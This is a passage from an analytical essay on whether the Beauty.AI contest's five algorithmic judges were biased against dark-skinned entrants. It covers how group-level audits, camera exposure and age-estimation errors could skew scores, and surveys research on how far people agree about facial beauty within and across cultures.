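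Alex Zhavoronkov admitted that, at the second stage, the programs sometimes discarded dark-skinned people's selfies taken in dim light. To produce the ratio of 0.57 without any other bias, the software would have had to discard about 43% of non-white entrants' selfies and none of the white entrants'. That is more than "sometimes" suggests, but a lower rate could have added to the effect of a gap in the scores. An overall failure rate would not show whether the software failed more often on non-white entrants. Hamel and Busch found that their face detector failed on 2.3% of pictures, but it could have failed much more often on a small group.

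The same problem affects tests of the judges' accuracy. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler gave The Guardian the example of Native Americans, who make up about 2% of the US population. A program could be wrong about every one of them and still be 98% accurate overall. An auditor would have to examine each group separately. For the wrinkle judge, this means asking people to mark the wrinkles on sample faces of every skin tone, then checking where the program finds too many or too few. Photographing the same people in bright and dim light would help separate the effect of skin tone from that of lighting.

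MADIS, the similarity judge, is harder to check because there is no correct answer to measure it against. An auditor could at least test whether its scores change when every racial group has the same number of models.

Counting the faces in the training data would not replace these tests. An audit has to test the finished programs, because two programs trained on the same faces can behave very differently. *Server, server in the cloud* describes two networks trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs. A simple network recognised the label "attractive" with at most 51.5% accuracy, about the same as a coin toss, while a larger one, already trained on everyday objects, reached 76.3%. The larger network also received bigger pictures, so its design was not the only difference.

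The fourth stage matters because small gaps can add up. According to Sackett and colleagues, the gap in an equally weighted total of *k* scores is the sum of the separate gaps divided by √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between the scores. If five uncorrelated judges each have a gap of 0.1, the total has a gap of 0.22. The result is the same if one judge has a gap of 0.5 and the other four have none, so an auditor who saw only the final ranking could not tell whether to repair one program or all five.

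Cosmetics Business reported that the organisers planned to check all submitted algorithms for discrimination before the next contest. Those checks would help with the scores, but they could miss problems in how the contest discarded photographs or combined results.

### The missing records

With the scores of all 6,000 entrants, an auditor would not have to infer so much from 44 people. The chance error in the difference between the white and non-white averages would be about 0.03 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.2 would be nearly seven times as large and easy to detect. For the 60 or so African entrants, the chance error would be about 0.13, still too large for a firm answer. The auditor would have to run the tests above even if the gap were clear, because the groups might also differ in age, cameras or actual wrinkles.

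The organisers did not publish those scores or the number of entrants from each group in each category. They also did not publish a list of rejected photographs, the rule for combining the five judges' results, or a breakdown of each judge's training pictures by skin tone.

The EEOC guideline allows an inference of adverse impact when an employer has kept no such records and a group is underrepresented in the job, because the employer is the one who could have kept them. A similar argument applies to Youth Laboratories, which had promised impartial judges and was the only party able to check them. This is a reason to hold the company responsible for the uncertainty, but a count of seven non-white winners still does not prove that the programs marked dark skin down.

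## Whether wrinkles, symmetry and apparent age are neutral measures of beauty

The organisers' argument for using programs as judges can be tested without the list of winners. They held that people's opinions of beauty are prejudiced, and that a machine could instead measure traits that are plainly there on the face. The Guardian's article, which Haverford College's *Sorelle Friedler talks algorithm bias* reproduces, calls these traits "objective factors". In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

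1. Smooth, clear skin, symmetry, a youthful look and a likeness to models make a face beautiful.
2. A program can measure these traits equally well on every face.
3. The traits favour no group of people.
4. So a ranking by these traits is an impartial ranking of beauty.

In their launch release, *Beauty.AI Announces the First International Beauty Contest*, the organisers promised algorithms that would measure "the criteria linked to perception of human beauty and health", and added that healthy people look more attractive whatever their age and nationality. However, they began the same release by stating that what matters in beauty is perception, and that perception is almost always biased. They need people's judgments of which faces are beautiful to justify scoring wrinkles rather than ear size, but those judgments can bring back the prejudice they wanted to remove.

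One could argue that some preferences are too widespread to count as prejudice, and there is some evidence for this. *When beauty filters reality* (Royal Society, 2024) describes an experiment in which raters found almost everyone more attractive with a beauty filter, and nobody less attractive. The results varied with age, sex and initial attractiveness, but not with ethnicity. However, such filters usually both smooth the skin and reshape the face, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the skin. Lewszyk and Wójcik (2023) also found that the same facial features matter more to some people than to others, so no formula that gives each feature a fixed weight can be right for everybody.

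By September 2016 the organisers had weakened their claim. Youth Laboratories then described the jury as five algorithms based on "different theories" of how to evaluate beauty, which left open the possibility that those theories were wrong.

| Judge | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| RYNKL | Compared creases and sagging with examples that people had scored | Who the scorers were, and how many of the faces were dark |
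| PIMPL | Searched for pimples and pigmentation with blob detection | Whether it compared a spot with the skin around it or with a fixed colour |
| Symmetry Master | Scored facial symmetry | Which points it measured, and whether it corrected for a turned head |
| AntiAgeist | Compared real age with apparent age | Whether its networks learned from true ages, people's guesses or both |
| MADIS | Compared entrants with models and actors of the same racial group | How many models each group had, and whether skin colour counted |

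The organisers admitted that the wrinkle database was thin and that selfies taken in dim light were rejected. Any other way skin tone could have affected the scores is inferred from how programs of this kind usually work.

### RYNKL and wrinkles

RYNKL mapped the areas around the mouth, eyes and forehead. According to Vice's *This App Maps Your Face Wrinkles to Help You Deal With Aging*, its "wrinkle index" included the depth of sagging and the width and number of creases. EAI's *AI can now guess your age, evaluate your wrinkles, and suggest treatment* explains that the app compared these areas with a large database of wrinkles that people had scored. Scores ran from 0, which was perfect, to 100.

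So people's judgements were still part of the system. Grading a wrinkle leaves less room for taste than grading a face, but people can disagree about how deep a wrinkle looks, especially on a type of skin they rarely see.

The contest may also have made the shortage of dark faces harder to fix. The app's funding announcement, RYNKL (2016), reports that press coverage of Beauty.AI brought in more participants and expanded RYNKL's training sets. If the first contest attracted the same mix of people as the second, three-quarters of the new faces came from white Europeans. More data of that kind would have improved the detector mainly for the people it already worked best on.

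Even a perfect wrinkle detector would favor some populations over others, because their skin wrinkles at different ages. In *Skin ageing* (2005), Nouveau-Richard, Yang and colleagues compared 160 Chinese women with 160 French women and found that wrinkles appeared about ten years later in the Chinese women. RYNKL scored people within their age group, so a Chinese woman of 45 would on average have scored better than a French woman of 45 even if the program made no errors. Black skin also tends to wrinkle later than white skin, because its deeper layer, the dermis, is thicker and more compact, and its melanin gives more protection from the sun.

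Accurate wrinkle scores would therefore probably have helped many of the entrants who did badly. If RYNKL contributed to the nearly all-white result, it probably did so by scoring dark skin inaccurately.

### PIMPL and spots

A common version of blob detection, the method Digital Trends mentions for PIMPL, makes a slightly blurred and a heavily blurred copy of the picture and subtracts one from the other. Large areas of even colour cancel out, and small patches remain. The program then counts the patches that exceed some threshold.

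A detector of this kind should not penalise an evenly dark face, because it responds to differences within the face. But if PIMPL compared each pixel with a fixed "normal" skin colour, it could have classified a dark face as one large patch of pigmentation. A current tool from Haut.AI, the skin-analysis company Georgievskaya now runs, suggests that developers do see the need for the local comparison. Its documentation, *Pigmentation Algorithm*, defines the target as patches up to several centimetres wide that are darker than the normal skin around them.

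Local comparison doesn't make the trait neutral, however. In the study of Chinese and French women, pigmented spots were severe in 30% of the Chinese women over 40 but in fewer than 8% of the French women at any age. PIMPL could have taken away the advantage that RYNKL gave, and who gained overall would have depended on how the two judges were weighted. Dark skin also tends to keep dark marks for months after a pimple has healed, so the same outbreak could lower a dark-skinned entrant's score for longer. Freckles could also have lowered pale entrants' scores.

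Spots are also hard to grade automatically. Standard neural networks have done worse on acne and pigment spots than a trivial program that gives every face the average grade. Better data can help. *Automatic Facial Skin Feature Detection for Everyone* (2022) used selfies on which volunteers trained by a dermatologist had marked acne, pigmentation and wrinkles. The selfies covered a range of skin tones, lighting conditions and severity of these features. The paper reported that a Unet++ network trained on the markings located all three features robustly across ethnicities and skin tones. This is some evidence that a program could measure skin equally well on every face, but the training data had to be collected for that purpose.

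### Cameras and dark skin

RYNKL and PIMPL could only use the detail that the camera recorded, and cameras have long recorded less of it on dark skin. Motherboard noted that manufacturers originally designed film to perform best on white skin. Lorna Roth's *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009) describes the reference cards that Kodak sent to photo laboratories, which for decades showed a white woman. Technicians adjusted the colours until her skin looked right. Roth found that complaints from makers of chocolate and wooden furniture, who wanted the browns of their products reproduced accurately, helped persuade Kodak to improve the film.

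Simple automatic exposure on a digital camera aims for a medium brightness across the whole scene, so a bright window behind an entrant makes the face darker. This hides detail in dark skin sooner than in light skin. The phone's software then sharpens the picture and corrects its colours, which can alter dark and light faces differently. Google later introduced its Real Tone feature to photograph darker skin more accurately.

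A hypothetical example shows how skin tone could affect a wrinkle score. One cheek reflects 36% of the light that falls on it and another reflects 10%. Each has a crease that is a fifth darker than the skin around it. In an ordinary, well-exposed digital photograph, the crease differs from the light cheek by about 16 brightness levels out of 255, and from the dark cheek by about 9. A detector that registers only differences of at least 12 levels would find the crease on the light cheek and miss the identical one on the dark cheek.

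When a program misses a wrinkle on a darker face, the entrant's score improves. Dim light could easily lower the score instead, because the camera amplifies a weak signal and produces grain, which a detector might mistake for spots or rough skin. Quartz suggested that the programs might have discarded unfamiliar pixels as bad input or accidentally penalized them.

Zhavoronkov, one of the organisers, acknowledged only that the quality control system "might have excluded several images" because of the background and the colour of the face, according to GineersNow's *The First Ever Beauty Contest Judged by Artificial Intelligence* (2017). This seems inconsistent with CEW's report that the company's wrinkle recognition could adapt to different lighting. Both could be true if quality control removed a picture before the wrinkle program analysed it, but then the program's adaptability would not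 have helped the person pictured.

### Symmetry Master

The organisers did not describe how Symmetry Master worked. Programs like it usually mark points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, draw a line down the middle of the face and measure how far the points on one side are from the mirror image of those on the other.

The measured symmetry of a face depends heavily on its pose. On a perfectly symmetrical face, the outer eye corners might lie 4.5 cm to either side of the middle and 4 cm behind the tip of the nose. If the head turns by 5 degrees, the nose shifts sideways relative to the eyes by 4 × sin 5°, or about 0.35 cm. One eye corner now appears about 4.1 cm from the nose and the other about 4.8 cm. A program that takes the nose as the middle and does not correct for the turn would measure a difference of 7 mm, even though the face is symmetrical. The students in the University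 of Virginia project had similar problems when they measured faces for the golden ratio, because posture, lighting and image quality interfered with their measurements.

Symmetry is still the best candidate for a trait that favours no group, since there is little reason to expect one racial group to have more symmetrical faces than another. But it says little about how attractive people find a face. Jones and Jaeger (2019), in *Biological Bases of Beauty Revisited*, tested this on women's faces in three ways. When people chose between versions of a face, greater symmetry had a small effect and greater averageness, meaning closeness to the typical face, had a large one. When people rated faces one at a time, averageness still mattered but symmetry had no effect. Finally, they trained a program to predict ratings from measurements of the faces. Averageness of shape and symmetry of skin texture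 improved its predictions, but symmetry of shape did not.

Symmetry Master therefore measured something nearly irrelevant to beauty if it scored the shape of the face. Comparing the skin on the two sides would have been more useful, but uneven lighting, such as a lamp to the entrant's left, could have distorted the score.

The organisers' decision to combine several traits has better support. Holzleitner, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Theory-Driven and Data-Driven Attractiveness Models*, used 594 photographs of young women and found that models based on a single trait predicted attractiveness rather poorly. A model that combined asymmetry, averageness, femininity, body mass and other traits did about as well as one that learned from the faces without any theory. But the researchers fitted their model to people's ratings, and there is no sign that the Beauty.AI organisers did the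 same when they combined the five judges.

### AntiAgeist and apparent age

AntiAgeist rewarded people who looked young for their age. According to Business Insider India, it predicted both an entrant's real age and how old people would think the entrant was. If the network making the second prediction was trained on people's guesses, it would also have learned their mistakes. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated in current AI technology*, found that programs overestimate the age of smiling faces, as people do, but by more. Smiling in a selfie could therefore have lowered an entrant's score.

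AntiAgeist rewarded women for looking young, evidently with no lower limit. Among the top five women aged 18 to 29, it gave its highest score to an 18-year-old whose age it estimated as 13. The idea that youth makes people attractive has some merit, but no sensible theory of adult beauty gives an adult top marks for looking like a child.

A more basic problem with scoring apparent age against real age is that the score mixes real differences in how old people look with the program's mistakes. If a program guesses 31 for a woman of 34, its developers would normally record an error of three years, but AntiAgeist would record three years of youthfulness. A program that always guessed people's real ages correctly would give every entrant a score of zero and be useless as a judge. A contest picks out the largest differences, whether they come from the entrant's looks or the program's mistakes.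 An entrant could also have gained five years of youthfulness by typing in an age five years too high.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests age-estimation software by measuring its mean absolute error, the average number of years by which a program is wrong in either direction. On the same database of visa photographs, this error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. The five-year gap that AntiAgeist rewarded was not much larger than a typical error for software of the time.

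ID Tech Wire's *No clear winner in NIST age estimation assessment* reports that the 2024 evaluation used about 11.5 million photographs, including police mug shots, webcam pictures from border crossings and photographs from immigration applications. NIST found that accuracy varied with image quality, sex, age and region of birth, and that errors were almost always larger for women. A program that did well on some groups could do poorly on others. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that the developer Idemia had the lowest errors at the time, 2.8 years on application photographs and 2.4 on mug shots, and also led the comparison of men and women born in six regions of the world.

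Since then the gaps have narrowed. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in the February 2026 update, the lowest error for South Asian women was 2.5 years. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by the 15 May update, both average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest programs. The developer Innovatrics had reduced its error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. Large differences between groups are therefore not inevitable, though entrants in 2016 were judged before these programs existed.

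The mean absolute error does not show who would gain from AntiAgeist, because it ignores whether the guesses are too high or too low. A program that guesses three years too high for half of a group and three years too low for the other half has a mean absolute error of three years. So does one that guesses three years too high for everyone, but then the whole group is rated three years less "youthful". *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's full report, helpfully also lists the average raw error for each group, which keeps the plus and minus signs.

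Even a small raw error matters at the top of a ranking. If a program's errors follow a bell curve around zero, a mean absolute error of 4.3 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.4 years. Overestimating one group's ages by a single year would then put that group 0.19 standard deviations behind. Like the gap of 0.2 discussed earlier, this would cut the group's chance of winning to a little over half if AntiAgeist were the only judge. The overall gap would fall to less than 0.1 standard deviations if there were four other judges with equal weight, no gap between groups and scores unrelated to AntiAgeist's.

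### MADIS and the comparison with actors

MADIS was the furthest from measuring plain facts, because somebody had to choose the models it compared people with. The comparison with famous actors was a separate program in the first contest, but EAI attributes it to MADIS, so the organisers may have merged the two later. According to the RYNKL funding announcement, global modelling agencies supplied some of the contest's algorithms. It does not name them, but a program that compares people with models would be an obvious one for an agency to supply.

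Jones and Jaeger's results for averageness give this judge better scientific support than Symmetry Master has. But the average of a group of models is not the average of the population, and the most attractive face may not be either one. *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness* (Perrett, May and Yoshikawa, 1994) found that people preferred the average of the most attractive faces to the average of the whole set. They found a third face, which exaggerated the differences between those two averages, more attractive still. A program that gives its top score to the models' average would mark the exaggerated face down. The part of MADIS that looked for distinctive traits might have corrected this, depending on how much it counted towards the score.

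Casting brings a local ideal into the comparison. If agencies and film studios prefer lighter-skinned people within each racial group, the average model of every group will be lighter than the group's average member. An entrant with darker skin would then score worse even though MADIS compared her only with models of her own race. The design would produce colourism while appearing to protect against racial bias. This depends on MADIS having compared skin colour, which a program working from pixels probably would do but one working only from the positions of facial features would not.

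The number of models in each group also matters. The organisers averaged the faces of 905 models and actors, and dividing them by race and sex must have left some groups much smaller than others. An average of only a few faces keeps some of their peculiarities, so entrants tend to lie further from it. If each measurement has variance σ² within a group, an entrant's expected squared distance from an average of *n* faces is proportional to σ²(1 + 1/*n*).

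Suppose one group has 300 models and another has 10, and MADIS uses 50 independent measurements. Even if entrants resemble their own group's models equally well, those in the group with 10 models will on average be nearly 5% further from the ideal. Distances based on 50 measurements vary little from person to person, so 5% is about half a standard deviation. Because the contest did not rank racial groups separately, having fewer models would have lowered the ranking of a group's entrants.

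### Measuring skin without ranking faces

People who build skin-analysis software today answer much of this criticism by saying that they no longer try to measure beauty. In Personal Care Insights' *Outsmarting AI beauty bias* (2023), Nick Howard of the company EveLab Insight describes its programs as making "objective health measurements of skin rather than subjective dimensions of beauty". Georgievskaya likewise says that Haut.AI puts skin concerns ahead of beauty standards. With this answer, they drop the claim that smooth skin makes a face beautiful rather than defend it.

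The reply is good for some purposes. Someone who tries a cream for dark spots can compare her scores from June and September, using the same phone in the same light. If the program always rates her skin tone as 10 points too spotty, the error cancels out when she compares the two scores. The scores can also help people choose products. Fortune's *Face scanning AI apps are giving cosmetics companies deeper connections* (2024) describes Neutrogena's Skin360 app being used this way, although experts warned against relying on such apps for medical concerns.

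Georgievskaya also takes equal measurement more seriously than the contest did. She concedes that the severity of a skin concern may differ with skin tone, which can lead to bias. Haut.AI's experts therefore compile "skin atlases" that describe each concern by skin tone, ethnicity and age. The company also tests its programs for fairness on a balanced set of pictures for each concern.

This defence uses the word "health" too broadly, though. Haut.AI's documentation describes a pigmentation score of 80 to 100 as relatively good skin condition and a score below 50 as an alerting one that might require a specialist. But many dark patches are harmless, and the preference for an even skin tone is partly a matter of taste. RYNKL's scale had the same flaw, since a perfect score of zero makes every healthy 70-year-old imperfect. Zhavoronkov openly defended that view, telling Vice that the first step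 towards a long, healthy life is "understanding that aging is bad". He may be right about the diseases of old age, but a wrinkle beside the eye is not a disease. Companies that sell skin products also have a commercial reason to describe ordinary skin as a problem.

Skin scores are also harder to separate from beauty in practice than in theory. The RYNKL app let users compare their wrinkles with those of their peers, which is already a minor form of competition.

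## How far people agree about beauty within and across cultures

A company can measure spots and wrinkles without deciding what makes a face beautiful, but a program that scores attractiveness has to learn a standard from people's opinions. It can learn a universal standard only if people everywhere share one. Published estimates of how far people agree range from about half to more than nine-tenths, largely because researchers mean different things by agreement.

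### Shared, cultural and private taste

*Shared taste* is the part of beauty ratings that people agree on. *Private taste* is the stable part that is specific to each person, such as a lifelong liking for crooked noses. *Cultural taste* falls between the two, because people within a culture share it with each other but not with outsiders.

An invented example shows how researchers separate agreement within a culture from agreement across cultures. Ann and Bea come from one country, Mei and Lin from another, and each woman rates four faces from 1 to 7.

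| Rater | Face P | Face Q | Face R | Face S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bea | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Mei | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Lin | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

All four women give a 4 on average, so none of them is more generous than the rest. Squaring each rating's distance from 4 and adding up the squares gives 48, a measure of how much the ratings vary. If all four had the same taste, each would give every face its mean rating, and the total would be 32. Shared taste therefore accounts for 32 of the 48, or two-thirds of the variation.

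In Ann and Bea's country, face Q averages 5 and face R averages 3, while in Mei and Lin's the averages are reversed. These differences from the overall means add 8, the part due to cultural taste. The last 8 comes from differences between each woman's ratings and her own country's averages, as when Ann gives face P a 7 and Bea gives it a 5. This part reflects private taste only if the women would give the same ratings a week later. Otherwise some of it is mood or carelessness, so researchers who want to measure private taste have people rate every face twice.

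The result also depends on who takes part. If only Ann and Bea were in the study, shared taste would account for 20 out of 24, or 83%, because cultural taste counts as shared when everyone in a study comes from the same country.

### Panels agree more than people do

The best-known evidence for a common standard is *Maxims or Myths of Beauty* (Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that pools the results of earlier studies. It measures agreement among adult raters in two ways, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

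| Who rated whom | Samples | Reliability of the panel's average | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same culture, same ethnic group | 88 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Same culture, different ethnic groups | 9 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Different cultures and ethnic groups | 17 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The panel figure estimates how closely the panel's average ratings would match those of a similar panel. It is high partly because averaging cancels out individual quirks. If pairs of raters correlate at *r* on average, a panel of *n* raters has a reliability of *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which approaches 1 as the panel grows, even if *r* is small.

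For *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had groups of about 47 women rate abstract paintings. Two women's ratings typically correlated at only about 0.2, but the reliability of the group's average was 0.92. By that second measure, people agree about abstract art almost as much as Langlois and colleagues found they agree about faces.

Langlois and colleagues preferred the panel figure because they wanted to know how raters in general would judge a face, not how well any two individuals would agree. That is sensible for predicting an average rating, but it can't settle whether beauty is in the eye of the beholder. The figures for pairs of raters address that question more directly, and for people of the same culture they are only about half what they would be if the raters agreed perfectly.

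The table also seems to show that people agree more with people from other cultures than with people from their own, which is hard to believe. The cross-cultural samples came from only nine studies, whose results differed greatly. Studies also use different sets of faces, and people agree easily when the faces range from very plain to very attractive.

### How much taste is private

To measure private taste directly, Leder and colleagues recruited 95 women aged 19 to 33, most of them psychology students in Vienna, and had them rate 100 white men's faces and 100 paintings from 1 to 7. The women repeated the ratings a week later. Half rated by their own taste and the other half by what they thought others would like.

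Among the women who used their own taste, the variance was 1.18 for shared taste and 0.68 for private taste. Private taste made up 0.68/(0.68 + 1.18), or about 36%, of the combined variance. Its share rises to 44% if a tendency to give high or low ratings to all faces also counts as private taste. For the paintings, private taste made up 74% by the first measure and 79% by the second.

This choice about generosity explains why later papers summarise Hönekopp (2006), the source of Leder and colleagues' method, differently. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* puts the shared part of stable taste in faces at about half, while *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly 60%. According to Leder and colleagues, Hönekopp found that when women judged men, the private share was 37% without generosity and 53%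 with it. The shared part was therefore 63% or 47%, so both summaries are defensible.

Comparing people's ratings with their own earlier ones also reveals private taste. The Viennese women's two sets of face ratings, made a week apart, correlated at about 0.80, but any two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.5, so most of their disagreement was not due to carelessness. People agree more about how masculine or feminine a face looks. For these judgments of unfamiliar faces, *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports a correlation of 0.87 between a person's own two ratings and 0.79 between different people's.

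People also seem to know the common standard even when they don't follow it. The women who rated by other people's taste agreed with each other more, and their private share fell to 27%. Their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who rated by their own taste, but were about 0.8 points higher. The question researchers ask can therefore change the scores without much changing the order of the faces.

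These percentages don't apply to a beauty contest. Leder and colleagues chose a varied set of faces because similar faces can make private taste seem to matter more. *Facial attractiveness*, a review of the research, gives contest entrants as an example of similar faces, and adds that private taste also counts for more when the raters are ethnically mixed. An international pageant is likely to have both similar entrants and ethnically mixed raters.

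### What twins can show

In 2015, Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues studied twins to find out why people differ in their taste in faces. According to New Statesman (2015), 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of fraternal twins rated the faces of 102 women and 98 men. Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if genes cause differences in taste, identical twins should be more alike. The researchers attributed about 22% of the variation to genes and 78% to environments unique to each person, such as friends and experiences.

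New Statesman reported that the twins agreed with each other 48% of the time, while Medical News Today described agreement of about 50% between one person and others in general. The second version fits the other studies better, in which such percentages are shares of the variation in ratings, not how often two people agree.

The 78% figure also needs careful interpretation. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* and pointed out that the original measure was very close to taste-typicality, their term for how closely a person's ratings match everybody else's. Two people can be equally untypical for opposite reasons, for example if one loves beards and the other dislikes them. For faces, they estimated that genes explained 33% of the variation in taste-typicality, unique environments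 and measurement error explained 67%, and the home that twins share explained almost none.

They then compared the twins' actual ratings. Averaged over faces, scenes and abstract pictures, the correlation was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Genes seem to have only a small effect on which pictures a person likes.

Biology may still have a lot to do with beauty, because twin studies explain only the differences between people. Genes give people two legs, but accidents and surgery cause most of the differences in how many legs people have. An inherited preference that everybody shares would likewise not show up in a twin study.

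Mind Hacks' *Social influences on the beautiful face* (2008) describes a study by Bronstad and Russell in which family and friends agreed with each other more than strangers did about which faces were attractive. Shared surroundings could explain this, but people may also choose friends and partners whose taste is similar to their own.

### What differs between cultures

In *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) looked for the features that people in two cultures like, which a correlation between the cultures' ratings doesn't reveal. They recruited 40 white Western European and 40 Chinese men, with an average age of 23. The Chinese men had lived in Britain for less than six months. Each man rated 1,950 computer-generated faces of 25-year-old women on a scale from 1 to 9, and half of each group saw faces of the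 other ethnicity.

The program varied the shape and colour of the faces at random, so the researchers could calculate for each man which changes went with higher ratings. Both groups liked faces smaller than average, with a prominent forehead and dark eyelids. The Europeans also liked a pouting mouth and darker, redder skin, while the Chinese men liked a higher bridge of the nose, a pointier chin and lighter skin. Cultural and individual differences explained similar amounts of the variation.

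The men partly applied their own culture's preferences to the other group's faces. The European men preferred darker, redder skin as strongly in Chinese faces as in European ones, but the Chinese men's preference for light skin was weaker when they judged European faces. A model trained on only one group's judgments could therefore give a higher score for a change in complexion that the other group dislikes.

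Zhan and colleagues concluded that their results contradict universal standards. That is right for complexion, but the features both groups liked are evidence for a common core. The sample was also limited to young heterosexual men, who judged young women. Only seven of the 467 real faces used to build the face generator were Black African, so the study provides very little evidence about African faces.

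Coetzee and colleagues (2014) asked Black South African and white Scottish students to rate the attractiveness of faces from both groups and found significant agreement. But the students agreed more about the Scottish faces than about the African ones, probably because Black South Africans are more familiar with white faces than Scots are with Black faces. When judging African women, the South Africans relied more on colour and the Scots more on shape.

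### Similar ratings, different winners

Two cultures can agree almost perfectly about beauty and still rate different faces highest. Suppose one gives five faces average ratings of 6.0, 5.8, 4, 3 and 2, and the other gives the same faces 5.8, 6.0, 4, 3 and 2. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is above 0.99, but the top-rated face is different in each.

Disagreement over ratings has a larger effect on who wins when there are few winners. If two juries from different cultures each chose 44 winners from 6,000 entrants, and their average ratings followed bell curves and correlated at 0.94, only about 28 people would appear on both lists. Two individuals whose ratings correlated at 0.5 would agree on about five winners.

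Much of a high correlation between juries comes from easy comparisons between faces that nearly everybody likes and faces that hardly anybody does. Among only the entrants whom one of these juries ranked in its top tenth, the correlation would drop from 0.94 to about 0.75. Small cultural differences therefore matter most among the top-ranked entrants, from whom a beauty contest chooses its winners.

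### Standards with a history and a social ranking

Europeans in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues preferred darker skin, but this preference is fairly recent. Before the twentieth century, fashionable Europeans avoided the sun because pale skin set them apart from people who worked outdoors. Liking tanned skin also does not mean liking dark-skinned people, and the white faces in the experiment were all variations on an average white woman.

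Sociologists who study colourism, such as Margaret Hunter and Ellis Monk, connect standards of beauty with social rank. In societies shaped by slavery and colonial rule, people with lighter skin have often been treated better, and people of every skin tone can learn to find light skin more beautiful. If so, agreement between a dominant and a subordinate group may reflect the dominant group's power to spread its standard.

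*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* draws on this research, which finds that people can disagree about who is most attractive but still agree about who is least attractive. Its three scoring models show the same pattern on AI-generated faces. One ranked White faces first and another ranked Korean faces first, but all three ranked Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three places. This ordering may partly reflect how the generators drew each group. Still, agreement between different rater pools is poor evidence that a ranking is fair, since the pools may share a prejudice.

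In *Cultural evolution of beauty standards*, Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 793,199 records of fashion models from advertisements, magazine covers, fashion shows and editorials over 25 years. Body types became more varied, but the typical model's body stayed the same. PsyPost's *New research shows fashion's plus-size models are still smaller* reports that the average female model's waist stayed at 60 to 61 centimetres and her hips at 88 to 89.

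The variety came mostly from adding a small number of plus-size models. According to the preprint *Cultural evolution of human beauty standards* (2025), non-white models were 4.5 times more likely to be plus-size, so the industry often met two demands for diversity with the same person. Boucherie and colleagues also found that the most prestigious jobs went disproportionately to thin models. They compared two attempts at regulation and suggest that numerical limits may reduce the number of underweight models better than flexible guidelines do.

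These records cover bodies and casting decisions, so they don't measure what the public finds beautiful in a face. But they show that a small group of professionals can present the same ideal to millions of people for decades, even though most bodies look nothing like it.

### Shared biology or shared media

Universalists hold that people everywhere have inherited some of the same preferences. Their best evidence comes from people with little exposure to fashion magazines. Six-month-old babies prefer to look at the faces that adults find attractive, according to the Association for Psychological Science. An evolutionary review, also called *Facial attractiveness*, reports appreciable agreement even within and between groups that have had little or no contact with Western standards. It argues that our ancestors evolved their preferences because some visible traits were signs of a good mate.

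Rhodes, in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, adds that people across cultures prefer average faces, symmetrical faces, and faces with clearly male or female features. People can share these preferences and still pick different winners, so a universalist can accept that tastes vary a great deal between individuals and cultures, as long as they have a common core.

The evidence for that core has weak points. A six-month-old baby has already seen many faces and may have learned what a normal one looks like. Zhan and colleagues also found that the most attractive features lay well away from the average and were not simply exaggerated femininity. This fits Perrett, May and Yoshikawa's finding that the average face is not the most attractive one. It doesn't quite contradict Rhodes, who claims only that averageness is attractive.

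Relativists can point to customs that outsiders find baffling. Grandas and colleagues, who work for the beauty-advice company Qoves, cite the Aka of Central Africa, who commonly file their teeth to points. One Aka woman compared unfiled teeth to a chimpanzee's. Laboratory studies tend to remove this kind of variation before anyone rates a face. Zhan and colleagues used faces without hair, and Leder and colleagues chose neutral expressions. By leaving out hairstyles, ornaments and smiles, researchers may exclude what cultures disagree about most.

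A second relativist argument concerns the media. Langlois and colleagues doubted from their results that standards of beauty come merely from the media, but they only presumed that raters in different countries had seen different media. Zhan and colleagues asked the men about foreign travel, friends and cultural societies, but those questions would not have excluded a man who had watched hundreds of foreign films.

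If shared media make people agree about beauty, agreement should grow as the same films and advertisements spread round the world. Newer cross-cultural studies in the meta-analysis did find more agreement than older ones, but better methods could also have produced that trend, and Langlois and colleagues saw no consistent pattern in these comparisons. A stronger test would follow isolated communities before and after they gained access to foreign media.

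The most plausible view is a moderate universalism, in which people across cultures share some standards of beauty but not all. It is hard to explain the findings on babies and isolated groups by advertising alone, or the opposite preferences for skin colour by a single inherited ideal. The shared standards are enough to separate many attractive faces from many unattractive ones, but they are much less useful for choosing between two attractive people from different parts of the world.

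### Hume and the qualified judge

Another way to defend a standard of taste is to say that some people judge better than others. David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) is the classic version. Hume presents the line that beauty "is no quality in things themselves" as a common opinion, though people often quote it as his conclusion. He then sets common sense against it, since nobody would take seriously a critic who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal.

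Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who need good sense, a delicate perception of detail, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap at the bottom.

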